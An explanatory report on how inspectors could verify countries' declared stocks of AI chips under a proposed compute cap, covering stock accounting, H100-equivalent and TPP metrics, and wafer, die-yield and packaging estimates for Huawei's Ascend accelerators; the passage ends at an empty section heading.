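# Verifying declared stocks of AI chips under a compute cap

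## What a compute cap limits and how compute is counted

A compute cap is a limit in an international agreement on the total AI computing power that a country may hold, or may add in a given period. This computing power comes from AI chips (also called AI accelerators), the processors that companies buy by the thousand to train AI models and run them for users. People who propose such caps mostly want to slow or halt the development of AI systems that they consider dangerous. They focus on hardware because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made in very few factories. No such cap is in force. Under a cap, each country would report the number, type and location of its chips (its declared stock), and the other parties would want a way to check the report.

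Most of what is known about checking a declared chip stock comes from work on export controls. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and analysts have tried to estimate from outside the country how many chips China has and how many it can make. They start from factory capacity, the share of chips that work, the supply of memory and the cost of production, all of which a treaty inspector would also want to know. Their results are the closest thing to a test of this method, which would work the same way for a producer in any other country.

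### What an agreement could limit

The simplest cap limits the stock, meaning the total computing power inside a country's borders at any time. An agreement could instead limit yearly production, so that existing chips stay where they are and the total grows slowly. It could limit the size of a single cluster, a group of chips that share work. Or it could limit the amount of arithmetic in each training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, usually in trillions (TFLOP/s).

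Limits on stock and production obviously need a count of chips. The other two need one as well. Inspectors who visit a declared cluster can count what is in the building, but they learn nothing about a second building unless they know how many chips the country has altogether. And the arithmetic in a training run is roughly

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × running time

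so anyone who knows how many chips a party could bring together in secret also knows how long a forbidden run would take.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt to the development of AI smarter than humans, and contains a full draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and subject runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to inspection. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Each party would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, listing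 the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips.

The number 16 follows from the formula above. Sixteen H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years, so someone with a hidden cluster of that size could reach the inspected range in about a week, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, which keeps hobbyists below the threshold. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as best guesses. According to a footnote to If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, the web version of the same definitions, the threshold is twice the limit described as clearly safe in the accompanying book. The coalition might have to lower it to 8, according to the draft's commentary. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce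 because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect little trouble finding clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

For new chips, inspectors would follow production from the making of memory and logic through packaging to installation in a declared facility. The same article lets the coalition's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, limit total annual production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues want the limit to allow replacement of old chips and modest growth, but to stop a country from building up a reserve that would let it leave the agreement and race ahead. They do not give a figure for the limit.

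*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives production limits a larger role. Producing countries would agree on quotas, divide them among their chipmakers, and require a licence for production above a set level. The scheme is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use, and on the oil producers' group OPEC. Chipmakers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data. A global registry would hold production volumes and sales records. The paper also leaves the size of the quota unspecified, which matters for verification because the error inspectors can tolerate depends on how close a party is likely to be to the limit.

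*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds production caps in only these two. Four of the eight include a compute threshold of any kind. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and Anthony Aguirre would prohibit speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s. These limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at their 16-bit speed. None of these proposals has been adopted, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

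### How an accelerator is made

The word "chip" is ambiguous, so counting chips requires a definition. A fab, or chip factory, starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines build the same circuit many times over on the wafer. Each copy is a die, and the fab cuts the dies apart and tests them, some of which turn out to be defective. The process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "7 nm", determines how densely the fab can pack transistors. The N3P process of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, fits roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million, so SMIC needs about twice the silicon for the same number of transistors. Both density figures come from a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips by Epoch AI, a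 research group that tracks AI hardware.

Logic dies do the arithmetic, and chipmaking machinery limits each one to about 850 square millimetres. They need data at high speed, which most leading accelerators get from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers produce HBM by stacking memory dies. A packaging plant then sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and joins them into one package. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator holds two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Some dies are lost at every stage, so there are always fewer in working accelerators than were made on the wafers.

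In this report, "AI chip" means the finished package, but engineers and journalists also call a single die a chip. Nvidia announced one of its server racks as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages. For that rack, a party that counted dies would declare twice as many chips as inspectors who counted packages would find, even if both counted honestly.

### The accounts

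Every method of estimating a country's stock comes down to one identity:

stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retired chips

The opening stock is whatever the country holds on the day the cap takes effect. Suppose it is 1,000,000 chips of one type, and that over the next year the country makes 400,000, imports 100,000, exports 50,000 and retires 80,000. It should then hold 1,370,000. If it declares 1,200,000, the unexplained difference is 170,000 chips. How much that difference matters depends on how accurately the inspectors know the other numbers. If they know the opening stock only to within 20%, that uncertainty alone is 200,000 chips, which could account for the whole difference. Later factory inspections do not reduce this uncertainty, because the opening figure carries forward into every later year.

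The terms describe physical movements, so smuggled chips count as imports. ChinaTalk's 2026 estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in effect applies this identity from the outside. It adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips and domestic output since 2020, but does not subtract chips that had burnt out, which raises the result by an unknown amount. It also includes computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which makes up more than a third of the total. Those rented machines would count towards the host country's total if the cap covered chips within a country's borders, and towards China's if it covered chips that a country's companies control. Negotiators would have to choose one rule for all countries, or some chips would be counted twice and others not at all.

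Retirement is the easiest part of the count to abuse, since a party can report a chip as scrap and keep running it in another building. Scher and colleagues would therefore count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction, and would forbid the salvage or resale of parts without permission. This rule makes the declared stock larger than the useful stock, but it ensures that chips are subtracted only after their destruction is certified.

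It helps to keep a separate count of each type of chip and convert the counts to a common unit of computing power only at the end. Two parties can then agree on how many chips there are even if they disagree about how much computing power each type should count for.

A declaration must be both correct and complete. It is incorrect if something in it is untrue, for example if the register lists 8,000 accelerators in a hall that holds 6,000, or if the racks hold a faster model than the one listed. It is incomplete if it leaves out something it should include. Inspectors check correctness by visiting the declared sites and counting the chips. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors can't visit a site that nobody has mentioned. Scher and colleagues note that the national authorities may have overlooked a cluster or the state may have hidden one on purpose, and that the other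 parties need some assurance about both possibilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail, and that without it inspectors see only what each party chooses to show.

The identity tests whether the register is complete without anyone having to find the missing chips. If factory and trade records imply 1,370,000 chips and the register lists 1,200,000, inspectors know that something is wrong even if they don't yet know where to look.

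A cluster threshold makes that test less precise. Under the 16-H100 rule, groups of chips below the line may lawfully stay off the register, and the parties promise only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these loose chips. A thousand small laboratories with fifteen H100s each would add 15,000 chips to the production records and none to the register. Scher and colleagues doubt that there are many loose chips, and a modest number does little harm to their aim of catching large training runs. But an agreement that capped the total stock would need a separate estimate of loose chips. Without one, lawful unregistered chips would account for an unknown part of the unexplained difference between the production records and the register.

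### H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a bare count of packages means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of one H100. Scher and colleagues fix the H100 at 990 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (the format FP16), and they give the same quantity in a second form, Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that US export rules also use:

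TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. The H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Manufacturers' TFLOP/s figures already count both the multiplication and the addition, so TPP can also be calculated as TFLOP/s times bit length.

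The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. The same H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, about double its 16-bit speed. Multiplying by 8 instead of 16 cancels the gain, so the TPP is 15,832, practically the same as at 16 bits. The TPP of a shipment or a cluster is the sum of its chips' TPPs. Under the US export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants are to sum the TPP of each integrated circuit, so exporters already do the arithmetic that a declaring party would have to do.

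Epoch AI and ChinaTalk instead divide a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. This gives the same answer as the draft agreement's definition for chips that, like the H100, double their speed when the bit length halves. The answers can differ for chips that do not fit this pattern, including one of the most important Chinese chips.

A ChinaTalk article equates 1,495,352 of Nvidia's H20s, a model designed for the Chinese market, with 223,658 H100e, or 0.15 each, which implies an 8-bit speed of about 296 TFLOP/s. The same article equates 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs with 498,971 H100e, or 0.77 each. The 910C has no native support for the 8-bit format FP8, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed instead. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 0.38 and undercount the computing power of every 910C by half. The usual 8-bit comparison works for Huawei's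 newer Ascend 950DT, whose 1,000 TFLOP/s divided by the H100's 1,979 gives 0.51.

| Chip | Peak speed used | H100 speed in that format | H100e per chip | TPP | Chips that make up 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 0.15 | about 2,370 | 6.7 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 759 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 989 TFLOP/s | 0.77 | about 12,150 | 1.3 million |
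| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 0.51 | 8,000 | 2.0 million |

The last column shows what a cap means in practice. Under a cap of one million H100e, a country could hold 1.3 million 910Cs or five times that many H20s. The 950DT is newer than the 910C but counts for less. Huawei gave it much smaller logic dies, probably because they are easier to make in quantity.

### What the unit leaves out

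H100e measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. It ignores how fast the chip can fetch data from memory (its memory bandwidth), how fast it can exchange data with other chips, and how good its software is. ChinaTalk uses the unit but criticises it, mainly by pointing to the H20. The H20 has a small fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, which is running a finished model for users.

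A language model produces text in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the user's input, and the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again at each step. The arithmetic units are idle much of the time during decode, so a chip with faster memory finishes sooner even if its peak speed is low. Huawei sells one logic design in two versions for this reason. The 950PR, for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT, for decode, has 4 terabytes per second, but both count as 0.51 H100e.

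The choice of metric also matters when counting a whole country's chips. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, if it could use only Chinese-made HBM, would produce just under one million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by total memory bandwidth, the share would be 3.2%. The 1% figure is probably more relevant to training large models, and the 3.2% figure may be more relevant to serving them. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's software to get less of the chips' peak performance in practice than Nvidia's does, which would lower Huawei's effective share.

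A capped party could also exploit the omission. After the United States tightened its limit on chip performance in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which fell below the new limit on arithmetic but had strong memory. A year earlier, the rules had depended on networking speed as well as arithmetic, so Nvidia had kept the arithmetic performance and cut the networking speed to make the H800, which ChinaTalk counts as a full H100e. Both times, Nvidia favored the kind of performance that the rules restricted less. A party under a cap written purely in H100e would have the same reason to do so.

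Both treaty proposals consider memory but count arithmetic operations instead. Scher and colleagues argue that operations per second matter more for AI training than a chip's other properties. Al Ramiah and colleagues find memory measures too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger and would keep them for secondary checks. This position is reasonable for an agreement about training runs but weaker for a cap on a country's total computing power, much of which goes into inference. Scher and colleagues concede that inference would also need controls once AI can do a substantial part of AI research. US regulators already use both kinds of measure. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) opens case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau only if a chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A treaty could also use both with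 little extra work. The register of declared chips lists each chip's type, which determines its bandwidth, so inspectors could compute a second total from the same list.

### What the text has to fix

The draft agreement gives the H100's speed at 16 bits, but it does not specify which number format to use for a chip whose TPP differs between formats. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13,500 TFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100e. If its 8-bit speed is less than half its 4-bit speed, the 8-bit figure gives a lower count, which the owner will prefer. Drafters could require the highest TPP that a chip reaches in any format it supports, which would also settle the case of the 910C without an exception. The problem is worse for limits in plain FLOP/s, which do not multiply speed by bit length to offset the higher speeds of shorter formats. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows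 about 100,000 H100s by their 16-bit speed but about 50,000 by their 8-bit speed.

Sparsity can double a figure in the same way. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and a manufacturer may advertise the speed that the chip would reach if a fixed share of the numbers were zeros. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) says that some companies publish this sparse figure, while Qualcomm usually quotes the dense one. On Nvidia's accelerators, the sparse figure is typically twice the dense one. The H100's sparse 16-bit speed is therefore almost the same as its dense 8-bit speed, and a reader cannot tell which one an unlabelled "1,979" refers to. The TPP formula rightly uses non-sparse operations, but the rule has to cover both speeds in the division. A party that divided its own chips' dense speed by the H100's sparse speed would halve its declared stock.

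The count also has to deal with parts that are not yet accelerators. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished chip, so at steady output about 40% of a year's production is in the pipeline as wafers, loose dies or memory stacks. If only finished packages count, a party close to its limit can stockpile tested dies and package them after it leaves the agreement. The risk is real, since Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. If dies count in full, the total includes many that will never work in a package, and some will appear twice, once as a die and once inside an accelerator. Separate ledgers for dies and memory stacks, with each part removed from its ledger when it enters a package, would avoid both problems.

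Consumer graphics cards are the most awkward case because they can run AI models and there are far too many of them to register one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, though they warn that new training methods may make such cards usable for work that now needs a data centre. Scher and colleagues avoid a sharp definition of an AI chip by adding up the computing power of all the chips in one place. If the total exceeds 16 H100e and the chips could train or run AI, inspectors must monitor them. This works for a cluster but not for a national total, where someone has to decide which products to count.

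Scher and colleagues mention large HBM capacity as one way to recognise current AI chips, and gaming cards don't use HBM. But Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI estimates makes up half of the company's accelerator output in 2026, probably uses a cheaper type of memory. A cap that counted only chips with HBM would then miss it. Judging by specifications, its closest Nvidia counterpart is the RTX Pro 6000, a professional graphics card with the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth, so drafters who count the Huawei chip will need a good reason to leave out the Nvidia card.

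## Calculating chip output from wafers, die size and yield

Domestic production is the part of the stock identity that an outsider can calculate from physical quantities. The calculation follows the silicon from the wafers that a fab starts to the accelerators that leave a packaging plant:

accelerators per year = wafer starts per month × 12 × share for AI chips × gross dies per wafer × die yield ÷ logic dies per accelerator × packaging yield

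Gross dies are all the complete dies on a wafer, working or not. Die yield is the share of them that work, and packaging yield is the share of assembled accelerators that work. Epoch AI reverses the calculation in the methodology for its dataset on chip components. It divides the number of accelerators that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold by dies per wafer and the two yields to find how many wafers those accelerators required. Inspectors could do the same with a declared output and compare the result with the fab's wafer records.

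### Wafer starts and the share for AI chips

Outsiders estimate a fab's wafer starts from company statements, equipment purchases and interviews. Estimates based on equipment can be too high. SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in early 2025, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The plant concerned had enough lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, for roughly twice that number, but it was short of tools for etching, deposition and inspection. An estimate based only on the lithography machines would have been about twice actual production.

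Wafer output is easier to estimate when a company publishes revenue by process node, as TSMC does. Epoch AI divides TSMC's quarterly revenue from 3 nm wafers by an estimated price per wafer. Its estimates for 2025 are 4% to 13% above those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

The count has to cover every fab that can run the process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown of a Huawei phone processor, reports that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7 nm processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. Huawei is also building its own fabs. An estimate for SMIC alone would therefore miss part of China's capacity.

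Some wafers are lost during production because machines or workers damage them or a processing step goes wrong. In *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes on chip manufacturing, Leachman (2014) calls the share of wafers that survive the "line yield" and keeps it separate from die yield. A line yield of 95% would reduce the calculated chip output by 5%. The examples below assume that every wafer survives.

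The share of wafers that goes to AI chips is harder to learn than the total, because a fab can change it within months without any visible change outside the building. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It projects that Huawei's Ascend accelerators will need at most 20,000. Phone processors compete for the same wafers and have been the better business for SMIC because they are small and yield well.

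One way to estimate the share is to subtract the wafers used for phones. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor measures about 140 mm². A wafer holds about 449 dies of that size, and at a 70% yield, 314 of them work. Thirty million phones a year would need about 95,000 wafers, or 8,000 a month. But Epoch AI says only that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, and each difference of 10 million phones a year changes the estimate by 2,700 wafers a month. The estimator also has to subtract wafers for laptops, servers and telecoms equipment.

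The four American designers in Epoch AI's dataset used only about 10% of TSMC's most advanced logic capacity in 2025. A low share is a poor guide to what a party could make later, because a country whose fabs mostly make phone chips could multiply its output of AI logic dies without building new fabs.

### Gross dies per wafer

The number of dies on a wafer depends mainly on die area. Outsiders usually learn this by buying the product, opening the package and photographing the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports, from such photographs, that the Ascend 910B's logic die measures 21.32 mm by 31.22 mm, or 665.61 mm². The newer Ascend 910C contains two of these dies.

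Dividing the area of the wafer by the area of the die gives too high a count, because rectangles do not fill a circle. The standard approximation subtracts a term for the dies that the edge cuts off:

N = πd² ÷ (4A) − πd ÷ √(2A)

N is the number of gross dies, d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. √(2A) is the diagonal of a square die, so the second term is the wafer's circumference divided by that diagonal. For the 910C's die on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80 dies. CSIS also counts roughly 80. For the Ascend 950, whose two logic dies measure about 400 mm² each, the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143 dies. Edge losses reduce the first term by 19% for the smaller die and 24% for the larger one.

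The formula leaves out the die's proportions, the strips that the saw removes between dies, and the outermost ring of the wafer, where fabs can't make usable circuits. Epoch AI allows 3 mm for that ring, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 mm and lowers the two counts to 77 and 137. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several formulas with exact counts for dies of different areas and shapes, and found coefficients that make each formula accurate enough. AnySilicon, a trade website with a calculator based on the standard formula, advises readers to get the final figure from the foundry. For an outside estimate, an error of about 4% is small compared with the errors that follow.

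### Defect density and yield models

A defect is any physical flaw that makes a circuit fail, such as a particle that bridges two wires or a pinhole in an insulating layer. Defect density, D, is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small die from the same line. According to CSIS, about 41.5% of the dies that TSMC made for Nvidia at 7 nm in 2020 were free of defects, while Apple's much smaller A12 phone processor yielded over 90% at roughly the same defect rate.

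If defects land independently and are equally likely to land anywhere, the number on each die follows a Poisson distribution with mean A × D, where A is now in square centimetres. The die works only if the number is zero, which gives the Poisson model:

Y = e^(−AD)

At 0.14 defects per cm², the 910C's die averages 0.93 defects and has a yield of 39%, while the 950's die averages 0.56 defects and has a yield of 57%.

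Defects on real wafers cluster, so their density varies between dies, wafers and batches. For a given average density, clustering raises the yield because more of the defects fall on dies that are already useless. UMBC's course slides *Design Verification & Testing* illustrate this with a wafer of 22 dies, of which 12 work when the defects are spread out and 17 work when they are clustered. Dies from areas of the wafer with many defects also fail more often later on, according to *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction*, which checked a model of clustering against data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors.

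To allow for clustering, engineers treat the defect density itself as random and average the Poisson yield over its possible values. The choice of distribution determines the model. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs introduced the method, and the model that now bears his name assumes a triangular distribution that runs from zero to twice the mean:

Y = [(1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ (AD)]²

A gamma distribution, a more flexible family of curves, gives the negative binomial model:

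Y = (1 + AD ÷ α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α is small when defects bunch tightly and large when they spread evenly. Leachman notes that the negative binomial model is practically the same as Poisson's when α is 10 or more and close to Murphy's when α is 5. When α is 1, it becomes the Seeds model, Y = 1 ÷ (1 + AD). The American industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted the negative binomial model, according to Semiconductor Digest. GlobalSino's online reference book *Electron microscopy* says that α values between 0.3 and 5 fit actual yields, a range wide enough to change a yield estimate considerably.

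| Model | 400 mm² die, D = 0.14 | 665 mm² die, D = 0.14 | 400 mm² die, D = 0.5 | 665 mm² die, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (no clustering) | 57% | 39% | 14% | 3.6% |
| Murphy | 59% | 42% | 19% | 8.4% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 61% | 47% | 25% | 14% |
| Seeds (α = 1) | 64% | 52% | 33% | 23% |

At the lower defect density, the yield of the 400 mm² die differs by seven percentage points depending on the model. At the higher density, the Seeds yield for the 665 mm² die is more than six times the Poisson yield. Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate for dies up to about 0.25 cm² or for fewer than one expected defect per die. For larger dies, he prefers the negative binomial model if the fab's defect data are good enough to estimate α. If they are not, he reports that engineers often use Murphy's model. The 910C's die is about 27 times the 0.25 cm² limit, and its 0.93 expected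 defects are just under the limit of one.

The choice of yield model matters most when someone estimates one product's yield from another's. Epoch AI supposes that Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor yields 70% and calculates that an 800 mm² die from the same line would yield 12%, which is the Poisson model's result. From the same 70%, Murphy's model gives 17% and the Seeds model gives 29%. An inspector who knew only the phone-chip yield, even exactly, would be unsure of the AI-chip yield by a factor of more than two.

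For the same reason, a defect density means little without the yield model used to calculate it. A 40% yield on the 910C's die implies 0.14 defects per cm² under the Poisson model and 0.23 under the Seeds model, so two analysts could quote those different densities and still agree on how many dies work.

Some dies fail for reasons other than random defects. For instance, films of material are often too thick or thin near the edge of the wafer, and whole rows of dies fail there. Engineers call these systematic losses and account for them by multiplying the defect yield by a second factor. In an example from Leachman covering 755 wafers, random defects alone would have left 51.8% of dies working, but systematic losses removed about a sixth of those, lowering the average yield to 43.1%. Someone who put that average into the Poisson formula would overestimate the defect density and then underestimate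 the yield of a larger die.

Inspectors can avoid most of this guesswork if they have access to wafer maps, which record the dies that worked and their positions. Leachman describes a technique called windowing, which treats groups of neighbouring dies as single larger dies that work only if every member works. He uses it to separate losses that grow with area from those that don't. Inspectors could use it to predict the yield of AI chips. Five adjacent Kirin dies cover 685 mm², about as much silicon as one 910C die, so the share of such groups in which every die works directly estimates the larger die's yield. Inspectors don't need to choose a model of how defects cluster, because the maps already reflect the clustering. The estimate would still be imperfect, since two designs can differ in how easily a flaw ruins them.

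### From good dies to finished accelerators

The teardowns that show the size of an accelerator's logic dies also show how many it contains. The estimator should count only dies from the wafers in question. Huawei's original Ascend 910, for example, held one compute die, one input/output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies that only filled space.

If a fab tests its dies before packaging, it can pair good ones with good ones, so an estimator can divide the number of good dies by two to get the number of two-die accelerators. Squaring the yield is right only when the manufacturer joins dies without knowing which ones work. Epoch AI makes that assumption for the stacked logic dies that Huawei plans to use in accelerators from 2030. About half of two-die stacks would work at a 70% die yield, and about 1% would work at a 12% yield.

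Some assemblies then fail during packaging, and the good dies inside them are lost. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, and Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei. TSMC's mature packaging lines reach 95% to 99%.

The accelerators finished in a given year come partly from wafers that the fab started the year before. Epoch AI allows about 10 weeks from a finished logic wafer to the sale of the accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14, on top of the time in the fab. This delay doesn't affect yearly output when production is steady, but it has a large effect when production is growing. Suppose that a fab has been starting 20,000 wafers a month and raises this evenly to 50,000 over a calendar year, and that each accelerator is finished five months after its wafer is started. The accelerators finished that year come from about 300,000 wafers, half the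 600,000 given by multiplying the December rate by 12. When Epoch AI estimated how many accelerators Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese memory, treating the published memory capacities as year-end rates and adding a five-month lag reduced the result by a factor of four.

### The 910C and the 950, worked in full

Suppose a fab devotes 20,000 wafer starts a month to one accelerator, production is steady, the defect density is 0.14 per cm² and 70% of packages work. The first column of figures shows the output for the 910C, and the second shows the output if the same wafers carried the 950's smaller dies.

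| Step | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield (Poisson) | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Good dies per wafer | about 32 | about 82 |
| Good dies per year | 7.6 million | 19.6 million |
| Pairs of good dies | 3.8 million | 9.8 million |
| Accelerators at 70% packaging yield | 2.65 million | 6.9 million |
| H100e | 2.0 million | 3.5 million |

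The result is the maximum number of chips that the supply of logic dies allows. Actual output can be lower if other parts, such as memory, are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators of all types in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, with memory as the main limit.

This kind of calculation also exposes errors in published estimates. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million gross dies of the 910C's size, of which about 630,000 would be good at a 39% yield, so the claim would be correct per year.

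Each 950 has about two-thirds of the 910C's rated computing power, but the same wafers yield 2.6 times as many 950s, so their total computing power is about 70% higher. Inspectors who know the wafer count but not the product could misjudge total computing power by that much. This comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, but SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, a newer process that may have more defects. The 950's advantage would disappear if its defect density were about 0.27 per cm² and the 910C's stayed at 0.14.

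### Which input moves the answer most

The next table varies one input of the 910C example at a time. The ranges are illustrative, but each is about as wide as an outsider's uncertainty might be.

| Input | Value in the example | Values tried | Accelerators per year (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts for the 910C | 20,000 a month | 10,000 to 30,000 | 1.3 to 4.0 |
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 77 | 2.5 |
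| Defect density | 0.14 per cm² | 0.28 to 0.07 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Yield model | Poisson | Seeds | 3.5 |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 60% to 90% | 2.3 to 3.4 |
| Months of finished output | 12 | 7 (first year of a new line) | 1.5 |

Defect density and wafer starts affect the estimate most. If errors in these two and in packaging yield all pushed it in the same direction, the estimate could range from about 0.45 million to 8.1 million accelerators. This is unlikely, but even one of the larger errors could hide the unexplained differences that inspectors would be looking for.

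The ranking changes if every input varies by the same percentage. A die 10% larger cuts the number of good dies per wafer by about 18%, because fewer dies fit and each is more likely to have a defect. A 10% fall in wafer starts or packaging yield cuts output by 10%, and a 10% rise in defect density cuts it by 9%. Output is therefore most sensitive to die area, which anyone with a sample and a microscope can measure to a fraction of a percent. Defect density is the largest source of error only because outsiders know so little about it. Some put SMIC's yield on this die nearer 20% and others nearer 40%, which under the Poisson model implies 0.24 or 0.14 defects per cm².

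Yield is also more sensitive to defect density on a worse process. Under the Poisson model, a small percentage change in D changes the yield by roughly A × D times that percentage. This multiplier is 0.93 in the example but 3.3 at 0.5 defects per cm², where a 10% rise in defects cuts output by 28%. Estimates for an immature producer are therefore less reliable than those for a mature one, even if analysts put the same effort into both.

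A party can also improve its yield without outsiders noticing. Patel and colleagues point out that better yields would let SMIC make more AI dies without devoting a larger share of its wafers to them. A rise from 20% to 40% doubles output without new buildings or extra wafers. Fabs also tend to improve with practice, so an inspector who measures the yield once and uses that figure for years will probably underestimate output.

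### How the process node enters

Transistor density determines how much area a design needs. SMIC's N+3 process is about half as dense as TSMC's N3P, so a design that takes 400 mm² on N3P would take about 793 mm² on N+3. At 0.14 defects per cm² on both lines, the TSMC wafer would give 82 good dies. The SMIC wafer would fit 65 dies, of which 33% would work, leaving about 22. The TSMC wafer would therefore give almost four times as many good dies.

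The defect densities are unlikely to be equal, however. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore has to use older machines and build up its finest patterns in several passes. TrendForce reports that, according to the Dutch manufacturer ASML, which makes both kinds of machine, a 7 nm chip takes nine steps with EUV and 34 with the older method. Each extra step can introduce defects. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 is about 5% denser than N6, an older TSMC process that does use EUV. They judge that achieving this density requires SMIC to use more complex patterning, which raises costs and makes the process harder to control.

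A designer can recover some of the loss by splitting the logic into smaller dies and joining them in the package. Two 400 mm² dies hold about as many transistors as one 793 mm² die, but a wafer gives 41 good pairs of the smaller die and only 22 good dies of the larger one. Huawei seems to have reasoned this way when it designed the 950, which depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese firms to reach reasonable yields and large volumes. However, the package is more complicated, and its assembly can fail in more ways.

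Transistor density is useful for forecasting a chip that does not exist yet. Analysts no longer need it once the chip is on sale, because the measured die area and rated speed already reflect it. An analyst who measures a die and then applies a further discount because SMIC's node is less dense counts the same disadvantage twice.

Ahmad and Wagner calculate their density figures from the area of two standard building blocks, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a circuit that stores one bit (40%). A real accelerator also contains large blocks of on-chip memory, which have shrunk much less than logic on recent nodes, so the 793 mm² in the example is probably too high for a design with a lot of memory.

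### Salvaging partly defective dies

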